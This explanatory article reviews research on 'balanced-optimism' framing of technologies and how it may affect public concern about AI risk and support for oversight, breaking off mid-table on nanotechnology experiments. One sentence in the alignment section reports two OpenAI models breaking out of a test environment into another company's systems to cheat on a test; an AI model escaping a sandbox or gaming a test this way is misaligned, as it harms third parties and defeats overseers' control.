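# Balanced-optimism framing of new technologies and public concern about AI risk

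## What balanced-optimism framing is and what it might change

Balanced-optimism framing presents a new technology by stating both its benefits and its dangers, then concluding that people can have the benefits if they manage the dangers. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave an example in a July 2023 blog post about artificial intelligence (AI), quoted by the technology news site Thurrott: "The risks are real, but I am optimistic that they can be managed." *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) reports that, in the same post, Gates placed the future of AI between the grim forecasts and the rosy ones.

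Researchers don't yet know how a sentence like that affects its readers. Some may remember the risks and others the optimism, and a reader who feels better about AI afterwards may or may not want fewer rules for it. Researchers have studied related messages for years, first about nanotechnology, genetically modified food and synthetic biology, and more recently about AI. But most of them tested something slightly different from what Gates wrote, so precise definitions matter.

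### Frames

A frame is the choice of which aspects of an issue a message stresses, which shapes what the issue seems to be about. Scholars have never agreed on a single definition (de Vreese and Lecheler, *Framing Theory*), but two accounts come up repeatedly. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani called a frame "a central organizing idea or story line" that gives meaning to events and suggests what a controversy is about (quoted in Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). Entman (1993, *Framing*) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience.

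Entman also listed four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgment and propose a remedy. In the Cold War frame of American foreign news, for instance, the problem was a civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgment was that their actions were atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side. Not every frame does all four, and Entman thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

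He illustrated the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described as letting 400 die. The two descriptions are equivalent, so only the wording can explain the gap. Messages about technology usually differ in content as well as wording. If one person reads only about cures and another only about weapons, they have received different information, and part of any difference in their opinions may reflect ordinary learning rather than framing.

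Two stock frames from science reporting stand out in public argument about AI. Nisbet and Scheufele's *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues* lists both. The "social progress" frame presents a technology as a way to solve problems or improve life. The "Pandora's box" frame, also labeled "Frankenstein's monster" or "runaway science", presents it as a possible catastrophe that is slipping out of human control. Brewer and colleagues found both in American news about AI from 2020. CBS described doctors and technologists using AI's computing power against the coronavirus, and the New York Times raised the prospect of a malevolent AI run amok. The Pandora's box frame can convey either a call for precaution or the fatalistic view that the path is chosen and action is futile. This ambiguity will matter for AI because only the call for precaution gives people a reason to want rules.

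The typology began with Gamson and Modigliani's study of nuclear energy, whose public image shows how thoroughly the usual frame around a technology can change. Nisbet (2009) recounts in *Communicating Climate Change* that for about two decades, Americans heard about nuclear power almost entirely as progress and economic strength. In the mid-1970s, consumer advocates began attacking the industry as a powerful special interest. The runaway frame took hold in the news after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, which happened a few weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor meltdown.

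The progress frame usually supports a technology and the Pandora's box frame usually opposes it, but Nisbet warns that any frame can carry arguments for, against or neither. Brewer and colleagues give the example of a "public accountability" frame, which is about who controls a technology and for whose good. One newspaper article used it to justify funding AI research for national security, and another used it to justify a ban on government use of facial recognition. Nisbet and Scheufele also list a "third way" frame, which offers a compromise between opposed positions. Balanced optimism often looks like a third way, but an author can say the dangers are manageable without conceding anything to either side.

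### One statement in five versions

The differences are easier to see with the facts held constant. Here is one short statement about AI, written five ways:

- **Benefits only:** "AI could help doctors catch cancers earlier and help scientists find new medicines."
- **Dangers only:** "AI could help criminals build weapons, and its makers could lose control of it."
- **Even-handed:** "AI could help doctors catch cancers earlier and help scientists find new medicines. It could also help criminals build weapons, and its makers could lose control of it."
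- **Concession, then hope:** "AI could help criminals build weapons, and its makers could lose control of it. But governments can manage those dangers by requiring safety tests before release, and then AI could help doctors catch cancers earlier and help scientists find new medicines."
- **Hope, then warning:** "AI could help doctors catch cancers earlier and help scientists find new medicines. But it could also help criminals build weapons, its makers could lose control of it, and no government is ready."

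| Version | Order | Weight | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | None | All on benefits | Implied approval | None |
| Dangers only | None | All on dangers | Implied alarm | None |
| Even-handed | Benefits first, though either would do | Equal | None | None |
| Concession, then hope | Dangers first | Leans to benefits | The dangers are manageable | Safety tests |
| Hope, then warning | Benefits first | Leans to dangers | Nobody is prepared | None |

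Only the concession followed by hope is balanced-optimism framing. An even-handed message, the kind experimenters have mostly used, contains the same benefits and dangers but leaves the reader to weigh them. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, for example, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) told some of their 1,936 American respondents that AI might improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, told others that it might disrupt lives and even end humanity, and gave a further group both statements in random order. That last group received competing frames (opposed frames shown to the same person), but nobody in it read that the dangers were manageable. Such studies provide evidence about even-handed messages. Applying their findings to Gates's sentence requires assuming that calling the dangers manageable makes no difference.

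The framing might make a big difference. The even-handed and hopeful versions differ in all four features in the table. If readers reacted differently to them, an experimenter could not tell whether the last sentence had stuck in their minds or the mention of safety tests had persuaded them. Separating these explanations would take more versions, such as a hopeful one without a remedy.

Hopeful messages without a remedy are easy to find. In 2023, according to Thurrott, Gates pointed to cars, personal computers and the internet as upheavals that had turned out well. Reassuring readers with precedents gives them nothing in particular to support. Reassuring them with a remedy does, because saying "governments can manage this by requiring tests" is also a way of arguing for tests. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took this second approach in a January 2026 essay, arguing that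 decisive and careful action can overcome AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Weight is the hardest of the four to define. Entman distinguished between scattering a few opposing facts through a news story and challenging its dominant frame. A reporter can do the former, follow every rule of objectivity, and still leave most readers with one interpretation. So an article with one clause on danger and twenty paragraphs on medical breakthroughs is balanced in that it mentions both, but in practice it is close to benefits only.

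The order in which a text presents risks and benefits can also be a misleading guide to its overall message. By August 2026 Gates had grown much more worried. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) describes an essay in which he set out the risks, then the benefits, and finished with a call for new institutions. The essay's overall message is a warning with a proposed remedy, since Gates also wrote that "right now we are not preparing for it" and that there was no plan. Judged by order alone, it would count as a concession followed by hope.

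### Five outcomes

Studies have used at least five measures of how a message changes people's minds, and these measures are not interchangeable.

Perceived risk, or concern, is how serious or likely a person judges a danger to be. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, measured it by asking 9,000 people in nine countries about job losses, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. They asked about benefits separately, since a person may see AI as both very beneficial and very risky, or as neither. Another common measure, whether people think the benefits outweigh the risks, doesn't distinguish these two views, because people who hold either one can answer "about equal".

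Attention is how readily a person thinks of an issue and how high they rank it against others. People can be concerned about something but give it little attention. For example, Nisbet reports that in a January 2009 American poll listing 20 policy problems, global warming ranked last, with 30 percent calling it a top priority. A message could therefore change attention without changing concern, or the reverse.

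Bingaman and colleagues measured support for development with questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. None of those questions measures support for oversight, meaning approval of rules, audits, safety standards or slower development. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) measured that directly in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by asking 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation.

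Liking a technology is worth distinguishing from opposing its regulation, because people who like a technology often want it regulated. Frequent flyers don't generally oppose aircraft inspections, and patients who are glad of a medicine still want it to have been tested. For them, regulation is part of what makes the technology worth having. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compares people who see AI mainly as an opportunity with people who see it mainly as a risk. Regulation still mattered to the opportunity group, but they formed their opinions about it on different grounds. Their support for legal rules depended on whether they judged existing policy adequate, while the risk group's attitudes were more closely tied to ideology and emotion.

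People can also want rules without wanting caution. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents were among those who agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, yet they showed no statistically clear preference for rules that put safety ahead of innovation. And people who are concerned about AI do not always oppose its use. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less willing to accept its military uses, but found them more willing. They suggest that some respondents may believe their own side must have a technology if it is dangerous. Because these are survey correlations, they cannot show what effect a message would have, but they do suggest that a fall in concern would not be enough to establish whether support for oversight had also fallen.

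### Four cases

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where substances can behave differently than they do at larger scales. Manufacturers use it in sunscreens, coatings and electronics, and medical researchers use it to deliver drugs. The main worry has been that the particles might harm people who inhale or absorb them.

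Genetically modified food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example to make a crop resist insects or survive weedkiller. Companies began selling it in the 1990s. Supporters point to better harvests, while critics fear for health and the environment and dislike the power it gives to seed companies.

In synthetic biology, researchers design and build stretches of DNA, or whole genomes, to give cells new functions, which goes further than moving a gene or two. They hope to use it to make medicines, fuels and materials. The dangers are that engineered organisms could be released by accident or that someone could deliberately create a disease, among others.

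AI alignment is the only one that is a problem rather than a technology. The problem is how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If developers fail, one possible result is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and nobody can correct or stop them. Pringle recounts a small-scale case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models hacked out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test.

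Concern about AI doesn't necessarily include concern about alignment. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) criticizes most surveys for asking how risky people find a technology in general without asking which risks they have in mind. Pringle lists the three major risks in Gates's 2026 essay as job losses, emboldened criminals and harm to children's development, which leaves out loss of control. A reader could come away from such an essay alarmed about AI without having thought about alignment.

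### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that balanced optimism calms people. Those who hear about the danger and the reassurance together would conclude that someone is handling the problem and turn to other things. Gates has come close to accusing his own industry of wanting this. In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that technology companies knowingly downplay AI's threats because too much money is at stake, while people who understand the systems worry in private. His claim is about the companies' motives and doesn't show that audiences actually calm down.

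Balance may instead make warnings more credible. Readers may find it harder to dismiss an enthusiast who admits to being worried than a critic who sees only danger. Writing about climate change, Nisbet similarly argues that vivid talk of catastrophe let opponents allege alarmism, and that frightening messages tend to produce fatalism when the audience doesn't learn what it can do. If so, a hopeful ending that includes a remedy might keep people engaged who would lose interest after a warning alone.

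Whether a study can show which view is right depends on what it compares the hopeful message with. A hopeful message that mentions dangers will probably leave people more worried than a message about benefits only and less worried than one about dangers only, but both views are consistent with those results. The even-handed message is a better comparison because it gives the same facts without the hopeful conclusion. If the calming view is right, adding that conclusion should lower concern, attention and support for oversight. If the credibility view is right, adding it should leave all three unchanged or raise them.

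The calming view could also be right about concern but wrong about support for oversight. Someone who reads that governments can manage AI by requiring safety tests may well come away less frightened but more in favour of such tests, having just heard of them.

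## What theories of persuasion predict about mixed messages

Theories of persuasion disagree about whether a reader who grows calmer about AI will also want fewer safety tests. Psychologists and political scientists developed these theories mainly by studying health campaigns, advertisements and political arguments. Few of their experiments used balanced-optimism messages, so applying the results here means extrapolating, sometimes a long way.

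### Adding up pros and cons

In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explained framing with an older idea from psychology, the expectancy-value model. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

A = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

A is a person's overall attitude to something. Each v is their rating of it on one consideration, and each w is how much that consideration counts for them at the moment. The weights add up to 1, so one consideration can gain weight only if another loses some.

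Suppose a reader has two thoughts about AI. She thinks it will help medicine, which she values at +4 on a scale from −5 to +5, and she thinks its makers could lose control of it, which she values at −4. Here is how her attitude might depend on what she has just read:

| What she read | Weight on medicine | Weight on loss of control | Attitude to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 − 1 = +2 |
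| Dangers only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Both, equally strong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Both, danger frame stronger | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 − 2.8 = −1.6 |

Opposing frames of equal strength cancel each other out, but if one is stronger, it shifts a reader's opinion in its direction, by less than if she had read it alone. In Chong and Druckman's account, a strong frame raises a consideration that people already understand and find relevant to the issue. Their experiments suggested that a frame's strength matters more than how often people hear it.

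A hopeful conclusion can change a value as well as a weight. If the reader comes to believe that developers can prevent a loss of control, she might revise the value she assigns to that risk from −4 to −1. With equal weights, her attitude is then 2 − 0.5 = +1.5, compared with 0 after the even-handed message. If she doesn't believe it, her attitude stays at 0.

The values correspond roughly to concern, and the weights to attention. In all four rows of the table, the reader thinks losing control of AI would be equally bad, so her concern is constant. But she gives the danger twice as much weight after the even-handed message as after the one about benefits.

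Support for oversight has to be calculated separately from the reader's attitude to AI, because she is evaluating something different. Suppose she rates safety tests +4 for preventing harm and −2 for delaying medicines. With equal weights, her attitude to tests is 2 − 1 = +1. A message that presents tests as the way to make AI safe might raise the weight on preventing harm to 0.75, which gives 3 − 0.5 = +2.5. A message that companies already have the dangers under control might instead convince her that further tests would prevent little harm. If this lowers her +4 rating to +1 and the weights stay equal, her attitude to tests becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Both messages could make her like AI more, but the first would raise her support for tests and the second would lower it.

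These numbers are invented, which points to the model's main weakness. Researchers can find weights to fit almost any result after the fact. To predict a result, they need to know what makes people change their weights and values.

### Answering a danger or merely mentioning it

These predictions might depend on whether a message responds to the danger it mentions. Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it argues for a position and also brings up the case against it. Balanced optimism is closer to a two-sided message than to an even-handed one, because it takes a side.

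*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports figures from O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of two-sided and one-sided messages. Messages that rebutted the other side were more persuasive than one-sided messages (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies), while messages that mentioned the other side without rebutting it were less persuasive (−0.05 across 65 studies).

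Those effects are small. A randomly chosen reader of a rebuttal will be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of a one-sided message about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. For a message that only mentions opposing arguments, the figure is about 47. Results also vary considerably between experiments, so a single new study could easily go the other way. Still, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) tested the ranking directly in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, using 17 messages, and found rebuttals the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then messages that only mention opposing arguments. A meta-analysis by Allen the following year produced the same order.

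So a writer who wants readers to welcome AI should either answer the dangers she raises or leave them out. "Criminals could use AI to build weapons, but governments can require safety tests" includes an answer. In his 2023 sentence, Gates says that the risks can be managed but not how, so it may work more like raising the risks without answering them. Anyone who proposes to manage a danger also accepts that it exists. The proposal rebuts the case for stopping the technology but not the claim that it is dangerous, so a reader could find it perfectly persuasive and still be worried.

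The studies also bear on the idea that balance makes warnings more credible. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, messages that rebutted the other side were more credible and more persuasive, while those that merely mentioned it were not clearly more credible. But the added credibility went to writers arguing for a position, and in balanced optimism that position is the hopeful one. Candour about dangers might therefore make the reassurance easier to believe without necessarily making people take the dangers seriously.

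*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* also reports that messages with an explicit conclusion were more persuasive than the same messages without one, with a correlation of about 0.10 across 17 studies. Specific conclusions had a similar advantage over general ones across another 18 studies. This is some reason to expect a hopeful verdict to persuade readers more than an even-handed list of benefits and risks, and "require tests before release" to persuade them more than "act responsibly". The gain is in agreement with whatever the writer recommends, so a more persuasive message that recommends tests should increase support for oversight.

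People think harder about topics that affect them personally, and the harder they think about a message, the more its persuasiveness depends on the strength of its arguments. A worker who expects AI to take his job will probably examine the claim that cars and computers turned out well more closely than someone who is only mildly curious. If the claim is a weak answer to his concern, it might persuade him little more than no answer would.

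The position of the answer could also matter. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 model predicts that people who revise their opinion after each piece of information will often give the last piece extra influence, which would favour ending on hope. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) tested order in three experiments with a total of 1,124 believers in homeopathy. They read about individual studies that supported it and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, those who read the consensus last were more likely to conclude that homeopathy doesn't work. The third experiment showed that this effect depended on a question about trust that the researchers had put between the two texts. Without the question, order made no difference. Newspaper articles rarely include such questions, so ending on hope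 may be only slightly better than opening with it.

An answer could have a longer-lasting effect through inoculation, an idea that the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He exposed people to a weak attack on one of their beliefs, together with a rebuttal, and found that they later resisted a stronger attack. Researchers now often use the method to teach people to recognise misleading tactics. *Inoculation Decreases Uncritical Acceptance of Herbal Product Reporting* (2026), for instance, used a random news generator to expose the tactics behind favourable coverage of herbal remedies.

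Balanced optimism could unintentionally inoculate readers against warnings. An article might say that AI could escape human control but that engineers know how to prevent it. Its readers see a weak form of the warning along with a rebuttal. When they later read a detailed argument that engineers don't know how to prevent it, they may feel that they have heard it before. An experiment that measured their opinions right after the first article would miss this effect. A writer can also inoculate readers against the usual reassurances by quoting and rebutting them.

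### One feeling for risk and benefit

Inoculation and rebuttal both work through arguments. A hopeful tone might lower concern without any argument, through the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling. People who feel good about nuclear power, for example, tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in 2000 by giving people information about only risks or only benefits. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and then rated them again. Depending on the group, the passages described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their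 average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the passage was only about risk. Similarly, students who read that a technology had high benefits gave it lower risk ratings on average, for all three technologies.

The averages fit the predictions more closely than individuals' ratings did. The passages moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, did not change in 31 percent and moved opposite to the prediction in 23 percent.

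In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They again found that risk and benefit ratings moved in opposite directions, except that reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. Risk ratings were also easier to shift than benefit ratings. But they point out that neither experiment showed that feelings caused the pattern. Readers might instead have reasoned, for example, that society would not tolerate a serious danger unless it got something valuable in return, or that a widely used technology must have passed some kind of inspection.

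Both experiments used one-sided passages, so they are closest to the benefits-only and dangers-only versions of a message. In balanced optimism, the dangers should worsen the reader's feeling and the hopeful conclusion should improve it. The heuristic therefore predicts less concern than an even-handed message would produce. It also predicts that the relief will spread to dangers the writer never discussed. Praise for AI that detects cancer could make a loss of control over AI seem less likely, although better cancer detection has no obvious bearing on that risk. Skimming may strengthen this effect, because Finucane's group found in another experiment that the link between risk and benefit ratings grew stronger under time pressure.

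The effect on support for oversight is less clear. If people want rules because AI gives them a bad feeling, a better feeling should weaken their support. But their support need not weaken if they want rules for the same reason they want aircraft inspections.

### The same text, opposite readings

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that people's feelings about a technology come partly from the values of the groups they belong to, not only from what they read about it. This theory is called cultural cognition.

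They sort values along two dimensions. One runs from hierarchy, a preference for distributing privileges and duties by fixed social rank, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism, a preference for letting people secure their own well-being without collective interference, to communitarianism, which gives the group responsibility for its members' basic needs. Egalitarians and communitarians tend to take technological risks seriously because doing so justifies regulating activities they associate with inequality and selfishness. Individualists tend to dismiss the same risks because they value free markets, and hierarchists tend to dismiss them because they hear an attack on the elites in charge. Individualists and hierarchists worry more about other risks, such as disruption to markets, so no group is simply more fearful than the others.

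Kahan and colleagues offer two reasons for the pattern. The first is that people's values give a technology a social meaning, such as mastery over nature or arrogance towards it, and that meaning makes them feel good or bad about the technology. The second is that people trust information from those who share their outlook, and are reluctant to adopt beliefs that would set them apart from people whose support they rely on. Someone's view of AI might therefore depend on whether Gates seems to share their outlook, regardless of what he writes.

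When people with opposed views read the same evidence, each may interpret it as support for what they already thought. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and it can leave readers further apart than before. An individualist can conclude from a balanced-optimism message that innovators will solve the problem, while an egalitarian can conclude that even an enthusiast admits the danger. If half the readers became one point more concerned and the other half one point less, the average wouldn't change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the frames had cancelled each other out. Kahan and colleagues found this kind of split when they gave people balanced information about nanotechnology.

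The theory also suggests that the choice of remedy affects whether people believe there is a danger. If individualists dismiss dangers partly because they dislike regulation, then saying "governments can manage this by requiring tests" gives them a reason to doubt the danger. A remedy that relies on private insurers or better engineering might not provoke the same reaction, but it would also do less to build support for public oversight.

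Research on two-sided messages gives some reason to doubt that such splits are universal. O'Keefe found that the audience's initial position had no substantial influence on how persuasive two-sided messages were compared with one-sided ones. But an initial opinion on a topic differs from a deep-seated value, and many of the topics in those studies probably hadn't divided social groups. Cultural cognition should matter most on topics that divide them.

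### The pull of bad news

Bad news often has more influence than equally good news, a tendency known as negativity bias. In an experiment on health news about dietary supplements, Secară and Opre (2026) found that repeated exposure to polarized stories changed people's stated attitudes but not their implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that people may not report. Negative stories had the strongest influence. Readers' initial attitudes made little difference, which is another reason not to expect biased assimilation in every case. The experiment compared favourable with unfavourable coverage, so it doesn't show what happens when a writer combines good and bad news with a verdict.

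In the expectancy-value model, negativity bias means that readers give a risk more weight than a benefit that gets equal space. If loss of control gets a weight of 0.6 and medicine 0.4, the attitude of the reader from the earlier example after an even-handed message is 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8 instead of 0. To bring her back to 0, a hopeful ending would have to persuade her that losing control is a third less bad or a third less likely than she thought, which a vague ending might not do.

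Negativity bias could also lead a reader who accepts the reassurance to still remember the danger, particularly if the writer described it vividly and the remedy in general terms. She would then be less concerned about AI than after an even-handed message, but would think of the danger readily.

### Fear with something to do about it

People may remember a danger without wanting rules to address it. Research on fear appeals is more directly relevant to whether they want such rules. A fear appeal describes a threat and recommends an action against it, as when a campaign shows smokers a diseased lung and gives them a number to call for help quitting.

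The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that people respond to fear appeals in two stages. They first judge how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. If it seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger; otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the problem or avoiding the subject.

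A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations relative to comparison groups. The effect was 0.43 for appeals that assured people that the action would work or that they could do it, and 0.21 for appeals without such assurance. A random person who saw an appeal with assurance would therefore score higher on these measures than a random member of the comparison group about 62 times in 100, compared with about 56 times for someone who saw an appeal without it. Some people in the comparison groups had seen a milder message and others had seen none, so the figures don't isolate the effect of adding fear to an otherwise identical text.

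The results only partly support Nisbet's worry that frightening messages without a remedy lead to fatalism. Those messages were less effective, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

Balanced optimism with a remedy is much like a fear appeal with assurance. "The dangers can be managed" implies that action would work, and "by requiring safety tests" specifies which action. On this theory, such a message should raise support for tests compared with an even-handed one, provided that the danger seems serious enough to need them. If the writer mentions the danger only in passing, readers may not be afraid enough for the remedy to matter.

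The parallel is weakest when it comes to who can act. Smokers can call the number themselves, but almost nobody reading about AI can test a model before release. The most that most readers can do is vote, complain or tell a pollster they approve of testing.

### Where the predictions conflict

Most of the theories predict that adding a hopeful conclusion to an even-handed message will reduce concern, though they differ on how much and for whom. They disagree more sharply about support for oversight. Support should fall along with concern if good feelings about AI make rules seem unnecessary, but it could rise as concern falls if people support rules once they believe the rules would work.

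The theories are least useful for predicting attention, because most of these researchers set out to explain what people think of something, not how often they think of it. Each prediction in the table compares balanced optimism with an even-handed message.

| Theory | Concern | Attention to the danger | Support for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectancy-value model | Falls if readers believe the conclusion | Depends on whether the ending shifts weight away from the danger | Rises if rules are the remedy; falls if the dangers seem already in hand |
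| Two-sided persuasion | Falls if the writer answers the danger well | No clear prediction | Rises if the writer argues for rules |
| Inoculation | Later warnings raise it less | No clear prediction | Later calls for rules may persuade less |
| Affect heuristic | Falls, even for dangers not mentioned | No clear prediction | Falls if support rests on bad feelings about AI |
| Cultural cognition | Rises in some groups and falls in others | No clear prediction | Splits by group, especially if the remedy is government regulation |
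| Negativity bias | Falls only a little | Stays high if the danger was vivid | Little change |
| Fear appeals | No clear prediction | May drop if readers see nothing they can do | Rises if the danger seems serious and the remedy workable |
| **Do they conflict?** | **Partly: on the size of the fall, and on whether all groups share it** | **Little, because few make a prediction** | **Yes: on whether support rises or falls** |

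## Experiments on nanotechnology, genetically modified food and synthetic biology

The experiments on nanotechnology, genetically modified food and synthetic biology did not compare an even-handed message with the same message with a hopeful conclusion added, which is the comparison that matters most for balanced optimism. In most of them, researchers compared one-sided or even-handed messages with each other or with no message. They asked whether people supported the technology or thought its benefits outweighed its risks, not whether people wanted it regulated.

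These experiments are still useful because they randomly assigned people to read different texts. If two groups ended up with different opinions, the text is the likely cause, which an ordinary poll can't establish. Nanotechnology was an especially suitable topic because few people had a settled opinion about it. In an American survey from December 2006, about 80 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Across the nanotechnology studies, naming a specific danger or benefit changed opinion modestly. An even-handed text barely changed the average opinion, partly because people with different values seem to have moved in opposite directions.

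### Specific dangers and vague ones

Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, put an experiment inside a national survey. According to *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005), interviewers telephoned 1,536 American adults in 2004 and read them a short definition of nanotechnology. Some respondents then heard more, such as its possible health benefits or possible harms, before answering questions about their feelings and opinions.

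Frames about the risks of nanotechnology influenced attitudes slightly more than frames about its benefits, but neither had much effect. Flagg reports that no frame changed attitudes by more than about 10 percent. People who heard about health benefits were less often angry about nanotechnology, and people who heard about health risks were less often hopeful, with changes of 9 or 10 percent. Hearing about risks made people think the technology was riskier, but generally did not persuade them that the risks outweighed the benefits. Even among those who heard about health benefits, only about half thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

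The small advantage of risk frames fits the idea that bad news influences people more than good news. But it could also arise because 83 percent of respondents were already somewhat or very hopeful about nanotechnology after hearing the definition, which left much more room for bad news to change their views than for good news.

Cobb also found that frames about particular risks and benefits had more influence than frames about the general merits of science. Schütz and Wiedemann (2008), in *Framing effects on risk perception of nanotechnology*, add that one of Cobb's negative frames, which mentioned no specific risk, had no effect. These results come from one-sided frames, so applying them to balanced optimism is a guess. If they hold for mixed messages, conceding only that a technology "has risks" may leave readers no more worried than omitting the concession. Mentioning engineered diseases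 might leave them more worried, even if the ending is reassuring.

Cobb found a larger effect on trust in the industry's business leaders. About half of Americans had little trust in them to minimize risks to people, compared with three-quarters of respondents who heard about risks other than health risks. News of dangers seems to have hurt the companies' reputation more than the technology's. Distrust of companies could plausibly lead people to want regulation, though someone can distrust both an industry and its regulators.

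### Who stands to profit

Schütz and Wiedemann's experiment suggests that people who know little about a technology judge its dangers partly by who will make money from it. In March 2005 they recruited 194 people in Innsbruck, Austria, mostly students, with a median age of 21. Everyone read a short factual introduction, then a passage on one kind of benefit (medical, economic or environmental) and a passage on the firms that would gain, either large multinationals or small and medium-sized businesses. None of the six versions mentioned a danger.

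Participants then estimated the probability of six bad outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Two were fairly ordinary hazards: harmless materials could turn toxic as nanoparticles, and nanoparticles could damage the environment. Three came from science fiction, including one in which tiny robots get out of control and threaten the human race. The last was that nanotechnology could lead to risks nobody knows about yet. Participants rated this last outcome the most likely and the science-fiction outcomes the least likely.

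The kind of benefit, whether hopes of fighting cancer or the commercial success of sun lotion and tennis rackets, made no statistically clear difference. The kind of company did make a difference for five of the six outcomes, including the runaway robots. Participants gave these outcomes higher probabilities after reading about multinationals. For three of the five, the typical answers differed by 10 to almost 30 percentage points.

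Some of these results are fragile, because testing six outcomes separately makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. Under a common correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, only the results for environmental damage and unknown risks would remain statistically significant. The passage on multinationals also claimed that nanotechnology would make them "even more powerful", so participants may have objected to concentrated power rather than to large companies as such.

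The three kinds of benefit did not clearly differ in their effect on concern. The experiment can't show whether reading about benefits reduces concern, because every participant read about a benefit. Testing that would have required a group that read about none.

Optimistic messages about a technology often come from people who profit from it, and these results give some reason to think that readers would view the technology less favorably for that reason. But participants in the Innsbruck experiment only read about the companies and did not read reassurances from them.

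### Even-handed information and people's values

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested an even-handed message about nanotechnology in December 2006. They surveyed American adults from an online panel and weighted the results to match the national population. About 1,500 people read only a brief, neutral description of the technology. About 350 others read the same description followed by two paragraphs, one on benefits and one on risks, in random order.

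The benefits included food containers that kill bacteria, stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The risks were that nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in or damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices could threaten privacy and national security. The paragraphs on benefits and risks were each about 70 words long but differed in certainty. The one on risks began with a statement that research was not yet conclusive, while the one on benefits listed types of products. Neither paragraph gave a verdict, and their order was random, so participants did not consistently read the benefits last.

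The sample size differs slightly between versions of the study. The 2007 working paper gives 1,850. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) gives 1,862 in the abstract and about 1,850 in the text. The team then published the work in *Nature Nanotechnology*, online in December 2008 and in print in 2009. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* gives 1,850 for that version. The number of people who read the even-handed message, 350, is more important for judging that message.

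The message had almost no effect on the average rating. On a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks), respondents who read the two paragraphs averaged 2.65, and those who did not averaged 2.66. Readers were more likely to think the benefits were greater (57 percent, compared with 53 percent of non-readers), but also more likely to think the risks were greater (38 percent, compared with 36), because fewer of them had no opinion. Among respondents with an opinion, about 60 percent in both groups thought the benefits were greater.

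Although the average stayed flat, some people's views shifted. Kahan's team sorted people by whether they leaned towards hierarchy or equality, and towards individualism or communitarianism. For people who read only the brief description, the 2007 paper gives the share of each type who thought the benefits were greater, along with each type's average score. For those who also read the two paragraphs, it breaks down only the average scores by type.

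| Type | Benefits greater, without information | Score without information | Score with information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 54% | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 47% | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
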